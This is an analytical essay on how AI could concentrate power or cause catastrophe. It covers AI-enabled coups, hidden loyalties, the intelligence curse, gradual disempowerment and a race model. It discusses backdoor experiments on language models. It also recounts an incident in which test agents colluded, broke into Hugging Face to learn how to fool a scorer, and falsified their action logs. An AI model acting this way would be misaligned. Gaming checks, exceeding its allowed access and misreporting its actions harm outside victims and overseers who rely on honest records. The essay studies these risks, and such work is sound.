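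AI already reduces the labour that police need to watch people and armies need to pick targets. If it could also replace the people who carry out orders, a ruler would have less reason to fear refusal. Owners might likewise depend less on their workers' cooperation. According to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, capital becomes a substitute for labour, and ownership of capital is much more concentrated than ownership of labour.

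Rulers also need subordinates to tell them what is happening. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials are withholding bad news from Xi Jinping and sometimes inventing good news to please him. Fear has made these officials obedient but less useful. An AI system that reported honestly could solve this problem. But models trained on their users' approval tend to flatter them, so a ruler who insisted on a pleasing model might still get false reports, and get them faster.

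### Twenty units or three

Suppose a president needs 20 army units to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI lets three units do the same work, the chance that all three obey is 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent. Each unit is as likely to refuse as before, but the president is about six times more likely to succeed because fewer people could stop him.

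Real soldiers care a lot about what other soldiers do. Drawing on coups in Ghana, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to end up on the side they expect to win. That is why plotters rush to capture broadcasting stations to make their victory sound certain.

To allow for this, suppose that half of all unlawful orders come with such a convincing story that nobody refuses, and that each unit refuses the other half with probability 0.2. On average, a unit still refuses one order in ten. But the chance that 20 units all obey is now (1 + 0.8^20) / 2, or about 51 per cent, and if AI reduces the number of units to three, the chance rises only to 76 per cent.

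| How the units decide | All 20 obey | All 3 obey |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 12% | 73% |
| Half of the orders convince everybody | 51% | 76% |
| All units run one AI model and act alike | 90% | 90% |

The bottom row is an extreme case. If one model controls every unit and all its copies make the same choice, the president faces only one possible refusal, however many machines he has. Actual copies can behave differently when given different instructions, and language models sometimes answer even the same question differently. But the copies share their training. A developer could therefore give a country a more reliable check than 20 colonels by training the model to refuse unlawful orders, or remove the check altogether by training it to obey the president.

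The example also assumes that one refusal would stop the order. If the president needs only 17 of the 20 units, and they decide independently, his chance of success is 87 per cent even without AI. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research institute Forethought describe how a small group could exploit this. They consider AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and AI that only a few people can use.

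AI systems could become loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. Suppose an army gives more and more jobs to AI systems because they are faster and cheaper than soldiers. The systems follow the chain of command, which ends with the head of state, and nobody has settled what they should do if he gives an illegal order. Once they can do enough of the work, he could order them to surround parliament. He could use an automated civil service in a similar way, for example by having the tax office audit his opponents.

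A hidden loyalty takes more preparation. Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him but behave normally in tests. The company uses the model to help build its successors, and the model passes the loyalty on to them. The government then buys one of these later models for its army, believing it will obey the army's commanders.

Experiments suggest that parts of this are possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on to another model through training data that contained only numbers, if both started from the same base model. A preference for owls is much simpler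 than loyalty to one person in situations that nobody has foreseen, and an army would presumably search harder for a hidden loyalty than these researchers did.

Exclusive access matters most if AI systems become much better than people at planning, hacking and designing weapons. If only a few officials or executives could use such a system, they would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff who could not resign or warn a journalist. They might use the system to take over other people's military systems or build their own weapons.

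Slow adoption is a good objection to all of this. Drones need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and an automated force would stop working within days if its mechanics went home. Armies also take years to buy new equipment, which gives legislators time to decide whom automated weapons should obey. Davidson and his co-authors reply that plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene. This only weakens the objection, because the plotters would still depend on thousands of human soldiers not intervening.

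A president's AI systems are also less useful for a coup if parliament, the courts and regional governments have equally good ones to detect and resist it. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to such systems, and told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that gradual changes deserve attention as well as sudden coups.

A president who turns an automated army on parliament fits the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power, since he could give the order only because he already held the office. A hidden loyalty fits the claim less clearly, because an engineer who planted one in a model might have had little power beforehand. But he could use it to command an army only if a state had put the model in charge of one.

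### When a state stops needing its workers

Even if no one seizes power, a government could also lose its reasons to look after people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this "the intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of that name. They model it on the resource curse, the theory that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to be badly governed because their rulers can live on the income from these resources and neglect the population.

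In this account, companies first use AI to replace junior staff, then more senior staff. Wages fall, and more income goes to the owners of AI systems and data centres. Governments start to get most of their money from those owners. Schools, hospitals and stable laws had been worth paying for partly because they made workers more productive, and that reason gradually disappears. By the time people notice, threatening to strike no longer achieves much.

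Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and adds $50,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back $15,000, a profit of $5,000. If competition from AI cuts the extra earnings to $20,000, the state gets back $6,000 and loses $4,000, so a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

Governments depend heavily on taxes from people. The US federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, though some of that is tax on investments. But governments also pay for people who bring in little revenue. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because pensioners vote. So people who lose their economic leverage can keep their political leverage for a long time. Drago and Laine's argument is strongest where elections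 are already weak or where AI also helps rulers escape them.

Oil states are an uncertain guide to how rulers would treat people whose cooperation AI had made unnecessary. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kuwait and Qatar need little tax from their citizens but still give them free schooling and health care. Those citizens have few ways to object, though, if a ruler decides to withdraw these benefits. Equatorial Guinea has had large oil revenues for decades, but most of its people are still poor.

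Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes bad government. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic than others, after allowing for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may have differed from the rest before they found any oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that a growing reliance on resources did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit.

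If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the income matters a great deal. Most of the profit from AI currently goes to private companies, so a government would have to tax them or take them over before it could fund itself from AI as some rulers do from oil. Oil producers also need few workers and few customers at home, while AI companies still sell mainly to businesses whose customers are people who earn wages.

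Owners also rely on the law more than the analogy suggests. A data centre belongs to its owner because courts recognise his title and police will remove anyone who takes it over. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, lost that protection in 2003, when the authorities arrested him and went on to break up his oil company. As long as governments answer to voters, voters can make them tax the owners of AI and share the money out. This is a good objection to the idea that owners could ignore everybody else, but it doesn't work against a ruler who commands the police, especially if the police are machines.

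The intelligence curse also depends on AI replacing most workers, which may take a long time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "not much" among the things that might happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In that scenario, bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up and the effects on the rest of the world take time. Schools and unions would then have longer to adapt. Slow adoption does not fully answer Drago and Laine, because a state's incentives to invest in its people could still weaken over fifty years instead of five.

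### Disempowerment without a ruler

In both of these accounts, some person or group gains the power that everyone else loses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which perhaps nobody gains that power, and which could come about without a coup, a dictator or a sudden takeover by AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People can steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence the systems simply because the systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second influence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. For example, no one had to plan for the coffee trade to be good for people. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want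 wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too.

If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people's labour no longer gives firms and governments a reason to respond to them, and strikes and boycotts lose force. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as keeping people addicted to a product, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than human staff would. Problems in one system can also spread to others. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can use the profits to influence politics and public opinion, and so get laws that let them replace more. Eventually, people may be unable to direct enough resources to meet their own needs.

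This can happen even if no executive wants it. Suppose a company's managers take a day to check each decision its AI makes, while a competitor lets its AI decide in a minute. If the AI's decisions are good enough, the careful company loses customers until it stops checking. Its managers could foresee this and still be unable to prevent it on their own.

People might not feel poor at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. They note that labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. If people's income from work doubled while the economy grew to 24 times its size, they could buy twice as much, but their share of total income would fall from 60 to 5 per cent. Absolute disempowerment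 could follow if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Competition among companies and states can reduce the risk of a coup by stopping any one of them from getting too far ahead. In this scenario, however, competition drives the problem, because it puts companies that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. A policy that helps against one danger can therefore make the other worse.

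Training AI systems to do what their users intend would not be enough either. Each company's AI could faithfully pursue that company's profits, and each army's AI could pursue that army's advantage, while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

The Kulveit team's scenario doesn't fit easily with the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. Governments and companies are involved at every step, but it isn't clear that any of them has the power to stop. The harm comes from their competition and their dependence on one another.

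Some early signs of it may be visible in Britain. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that an act of Parliament already contains text from a language model. He interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament, most of them anonymously, and describes models drafting officials' emails, summarising ministers' briefings and writing speeches. He worries that British institutions are handing power to products that American and Chinese companies control.

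These cases are evidence that officials use AI a great deal, but only weak evidence that they have lost influence. People used to draft laws for ministers who barely read them, and Parliament still had to vote. We would learn more from how often officials change a model's drafts, and from whether a ministry could still do its work without the software for a month.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably objects that scenarios like this one assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. If millions of people lost their jobs, the resulting riots, bank failures or new laws could cut off the investment that better AI requires. Such a crisis would be bad, but it might leave people with enough influence to change course.

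Others think AI could give citizens more power. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that voters could have AI agents check what politicians say against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He sees this as one of two possible scenarios, the other being closer to Orwell's *1984*. Being better informed would help voters wherever ignorance keeps them from using their power. It would help them less if their government did not need their support, because they would know more about its deceptions without gaining power over it.

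Shareholders could also object that they would still own the machines and could tell them what to do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems would work too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee closely. This matters less if the owners only want to know about results. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers they have never met, but they can replace managers whose results disappoint them. They could probably do the same with an AI, as long as other people could still tell them honestly how it was performing.

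AI companies have begun to argue about whether they plan to give up this oversight. *Being Against Handoverism* uses "handoverism" to mean letting AI systems take charge. It quotes a report, based on unnamed sources, that executives at other companies are criticising a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The essay treats this report as largely OpenAI's account of a competitor. Jan Leike of Anthropic denies that there is a silent consensus for handing over, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. The essay argues that most companies do not want a handover but have no better plan. Such a company could hand over control gradually even though its leaders oppose the idea.

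### The odds for presidents and executives

In November 2026 Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer called nonplus, which estimates how likely the more deliberate routes are. It gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that someone builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate therefore excludes futures in which AI systems act against everybody's wishes.

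The 23 per cent applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who thinks there is a one in two chance of that should put the overall probability at about 12 per cent, plus the chance that an assumption fails and such a concentration happens anyway.

On this estimate, presidents and other national leaders are behind most of the danger. Two routes contribute more than any others: an autocratic state could pull ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader could join forces with a top AI company. Heads of AI companies acting alone account for only about 8 per cent of the risk, mainly because their governments could notice the growing threat and are strong enough to block it.

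Governments have stopped powerful companies before. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market flotation of Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, ten days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. The US Defense Department threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without two clauses in a contract, and later excluded the company from its supply chain over them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call that dispute a warning shot. It at least shows that a president may use his power over an AI company to get its help as well as to restrain it.

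The numbers deserve little weight. The writer describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives them wide ranges. Dividing a question into steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it doesn't make the guesses accurate. If a route to power has five steps, and each has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole route has a 24 per cent chance. Making each step 10 percentage points less likely lowers that figure to 12 per cent, and making each 10 points more likely raises it to 44 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which of these sets of guesses was best.

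Other people's guesses are much higher. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that we are heading for stable autocracy by default at over 50 per cent, based partly on a simulation in which the time to prevent it runs out around 2027. It would be a mistake to average the two estimates, because they concern different outcomes: a stable autocracy need not put 25 people in control of the whole world.

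Anyone who gained this much power might keep it for a very long time. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that such rulers would probably use their advantage in AI to secure their regime. Past dictators grew old, quarrelled with their generals or lost track of what was happening in the provinces. AI could help rulers avoid at least the last two problems, so people who doubt the 23 per cent figure may still think the risk worth studying.

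Ajeya Cotra is more worried about companies. The leading ones are now only a few months apart, so none can do much that the others can't. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this could change if AI systems take over AI research and greatly accelerate it. If one company is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster, it will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace by the time its closest rival reaches the same point.

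A government might then need the leading company's AI to protect its computers and its army against attacks by equally capable AI, because no other AI could do it. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the US military. She thinks both possibilities depend heavily on how fast AI progress becomes.

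Cotra and the Forethought post disagree less than they seem to. A government can stop a company if it sees the danger in time and doesn't yet depend on the company for its defence. Cotra describes what could happen if progress is so fast that the government sees the danger too late and already depends on the company. If progress were slower, officials would have years to learn what the company could do, and its rivals would have time to catch up. How much a government sees also depends partly on what the company tells it, and OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

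The East India Company is the favourite historical comparison for this danger, and Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* likens it to SpaceX. The company started as a trading business and came to rule much of India, with an army that was once larger than Britain's, which shows that private firms can acquire the powers of a state. But the British Parliament regulated the company from the 1770s and abolished its rule in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers had rebelled. SpaceX has no army or territory, and its rockets fly with government permission. The comparison would be more apt if a company could get soldiers who never rebelled, but nobody has yet seen such soldiers.

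Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The president's staff might then decide what the most capable models were trained to do. That would shift the danger from a chief executive with too much power back to a president with too much power, and there would be one fewer independent body able to refuse him.

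Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules that would both need an outside body to check that companies complied. One would require companies to put any model they use internally on sale to everyone. This would stop a company from secretly getting far ahead, but it would also give more people who might misuse the most capable models access to them.

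The other rule would make companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Such models would have been no use to a president like Yoon if they recognised his order as illegal. They would protect less well against a ruler who could change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members in prison or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. Developers would have to decide in advance what a law-abiding model should do after a vote like that.

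## Can AI cause a catastrophe without a powerful institution behind it?

Critics have raised two objections to the claim that harm on the largest scale requires a powerful institution. A developer can make a model loyal to the law, or to a president, only if training gives the model the goals the developer wants, and many researchers doubt that current methods can do this. If they are right, an AI system could cause a disaster that no ruler or company intended, even if nobody had put it in charge of an army. Other critics worry about AI that does exactly what its users want, because some users with no political office, no soldiers and little money may want to kill a great many people.

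### A system that gains power by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the first objection in its most confident form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, and nobody can yet read its goals off the numbers.
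2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks makes it good at pursuing goals despite obstacles.
3. The goals it ends up with will differ from the ones its developers intended, and the difference will matter once the system has options that it lacked in training.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that has more resources and that nobody can switch off.
5. A system much more capable than people could get those resources even if people tried to stop it.
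6. Such a system would have no reason to leave people what they need to live.

They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

The third premise rests partly on a comparison with evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they liked sweet food, because sweetness was a sign of energy. Their descendants now use chemistry to make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Someone who had only watched the ancestors eat fruit could not have told whether they were after the energy or the taste. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers similarly cannot tell what goals a model has from its good behavior in training.

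The fifth premise weakens the combination claim most. If we count only the power that the people running a system already had, a system that starts with none and acquires its own is a clear counterexample. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such a system might steal money, run copies of itself on other people's computers, and pay or trick people into doing physical work. They don't claim to know which of these it would do. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves either, but can safely predict that it will win. A sceptic might answer that chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI system starts with only the access that people give it.

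A more cautious version comes from Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* It has four premises:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. People may not be able to control such a system.
3. How capable a system is doesn't determine what goals it has.
4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as improving themselves, that conflict with human interests.

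They conclude from these that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. This conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and it needs much weaker premises. For example, it requires only that training can go wrong, not that it usually does.

Vold and Harris also discuss reasons why a system might never gain such an advantage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has speculated that every kind of intelligence may run into a "wall" of growing complexity. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that each improvement might require more resources than it was worth, or that developers might not give a system a motive to improve itself. Vold and Harris reply that the argument needs only a non-zero chance that such obstacles are absent. That is enough to establish a possibility, but they decline to estimate how large the chance is, which a government deciding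 how to spend its money would want to know.

Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious about the fourth premise too. They think controlling more resources may help a system reach its goals, but this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist correction. They also think an autonomous system would need more than capability to cause a disaster. It would need freedom to act, access to the outside world, the ability to keep going, and safeguards too weak to stop it. If so, institutions still matter a great deal, because they supply the initial access and decide how strong the safeguards are.

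### What a few people can do

The worry about weak actors is that AI could give anybody the skill to make chemical or biological weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. It had also tried to spread disease, with no known deaths. The cult had thousands of followers, trained scientists, a great deal of money and the will to kill, but not enough skill. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax in an army laboratory. If so, he had his skill and materials because of his job with the state.

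Early studies tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans by teams with a language model and the internet and plans by teams with only the internet. But in a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored an average of 63 per cent on a planning task, against 25 per cent for people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

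Carrying out a plan takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. The best test so far of whether AI helps with this is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted harmless versions of laboratory work relevant to producing a virus, half with language models and half with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

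This null result isn't very reassuring, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. It doesn't show how much AI would help a biology graduate. Nobody has shown that amateurs can complete every step with AI, so this counterexample to the combination claim remains hypothetical.

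The evidence on hacking is stronger, because an attacker needs no laboratory and an AI system can do much of the work itself. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and blackmail them with stolen data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. A few months later it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a handful of those attacks succeeded, partly because some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

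These attacks harmed their victims badly but fell far short of a catastrophe. Russian military intelligence carried out NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage. States still have better hackers and more time. But open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that gap doesn't grow, anyone will be able to download a model in 2027 that matches the best hacking models of 2026, and no company will be able to withdraw it.

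### Ability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known reply to both objections. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that people who fear superintelligence confuse a system's capabilities with its power, meaning its ability to change its environment.

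Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model has more ability, but gains power only when somebody connects it to something that matters, such as a bank account or a power grid. Organisations decide whether to do that, and they can require the system to perform well first in settings where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, the owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. For systems that get access, they recommend ordinary controls, including audits, monitoring, devices that fail safely, and permission to use only what the task requires. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

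This directly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's fifth premise. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to treat the step from capability to power as nearly automatic, so they concentrate on what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can keep people safe at that step.

They give a related answer about weak actors. A request for a model to find a flaw in a program doesn't show whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it. So they have less confidence in training models to refuse than in protecting likely targets, and they point out that defenders can use AI to find the flaws first. This works better for software than for biology, since a company can repair a program in a day but nobody can repair human immune systems that quickly.

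AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the most aggressive users, not the average ones, will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. If that is typical, employees often hand over their institutions' power one question at a time, without the institutions deciding to do so. The essay also argues that large differences in intelligence matter even if nobody can measure intelligence exactly. We may not be able to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew, and we couldn't predict much about either man without knowing that.

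### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents did, with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group, taking part. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

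No person had told the agents to do this. Each had to break into a particular program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. The people who wrote the test had made some of these tasks impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

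Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Earlier reports, including one in Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the proof was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

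When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. By then the agents had obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

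Someone who thinks capable AI is dangerous whoever holds it can point out that the agents themselves acquired most of what they used. OpenAI had not given them a way to talk to each other, open access to the internet or other people's passwords. The agents acquired these things because they were useful for many purposes, much as the fourth premise of Yudkowsky and Soares predicts. Some recognised that they were breaking the rules and continued. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's computers, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority over it, posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is worrying because people rely on such records to find out what an AI system has done. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

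Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". The agents that did attack were trying to pass a test, and METR found no plan to escape permanently. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, though METR doesn't know why they stopped.

The same reports can also support the view that the institution is to blame. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It gave some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers can get, and the agents that reasoned longest drove the attack. The agents had no acceptable way to give up on an impossible task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, but the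 people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI's checks after the attack support this reading. The company found that its current monitoring system, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found in a new test that giving a model the same instructions and software as ChatGPT could make it more than a hundred times less likely to compromise the systems around it. Even so, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents may still see some misbehave, and on 8 July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

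We would need to see the same agents in a small laboratory's test to separate the two explanations, but the reports allow a partial guess. Agents first reached the internet in May, weeks before this test, after just one of them found a way. A small laboratory with a copy of the model might therefore have lost control of it too. But the attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents pooling their work, and METR thinks they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. A small laboratory could not have paid for that many agents. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to investigate. So the loss of control seems to have required a capable model and a weak barrier, while the scale of the attack required a rich company.

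The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless. But a sample of only major AI companies cannot show what the same systems would do if someone else controlled them, just as the Chinese procurement data could not show what facial recognition does in a democracy.

These findings also depend heavily on OpenAI. It chose the period that the outside investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any important removal. The investigators spent six days on its premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's report, the source for the claim that its monitoring would have worked. A company has an interest in describing an accident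 as something its existing tools could have prevented. Still, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The attack casts doubt on several of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, they wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, but the model that led this attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They also expected a system to prove itself in low-stakes work before anyone trusted it with more, but here the harm came from the low-stakes work, a test on isolated computers. And institutions can withhold power from a system only if it can't take power from others without their consent, whereas Hugging Face had no say in what access OpenAI's agents got.

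Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, monitoring and tighter permissions, holds up better. OpenAI's tests lacked both, and the company added them afterwards. The agents also still depended on the company's computers, so it could stop them once it knew. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this a serious but ordinary industrial accident, of the kind that led to safer boilers and aircraft. But that reply assumes institutions will use the controls they have, and OpenAI had a working monitoring system that it did not apply to these tests.

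### A race between developers

Companies may neglect controls because they are afraid of falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study this. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster is 1 − s for that team's s.

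A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the second team and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it chooses to win. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The second team could then win only by going below 0.2. That would be worth less than 0.2 to it, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins at a safety level of 0.4 with a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred it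 to win more safely.

In this version of the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of a disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. More teams make the race more dangerous because the front two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of a disaster is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five.

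Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can still win while taking more precautions. Knowing less can also reduce the danger. Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability both choose complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. This result complicates the case for having companies publish more about what their models can do.

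Real companies have more options than these teams. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and accepted what it called significant costs and delays. It also has to consider customers, courts and regulators, none of which appear in the model.

A supporter of the combination claim might answer the misalignment objection by pointing to the race. In the model, a team without rivals chooses complete safety and there is no disaster. The supporter could then argue that misaligned AI is dangerous because powerful companies and states compete to build it and nobody can make them all stop. But the argument would apply equally to a race between small developers, so it shows more clearly that competition is dangerous than that power is.

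The model also assumes that a careless team's AI will cause a disaster. It doesn't explain why a badly made AI would be more dangerous than a badly made household appliance, and an explanation would need something like the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares. But they deny another of the model's assumptions, that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough.

The result changes a lot if there is a limit to how safe anyone can make the AI. Suppose nobody knows how to make it safer than 0.3. The leader in the example would then choose 0.3 with or without a rival, and the chance of a disaster would be 70 per cent. If the limit were 0.9, the chance would be 60 per cent with a rival and 10 per cent without one, so competition would account for most of the danger. The race can explain why companies skip safety work they know how to do, but the danger from unsolved technical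 problems isn't caused by power.

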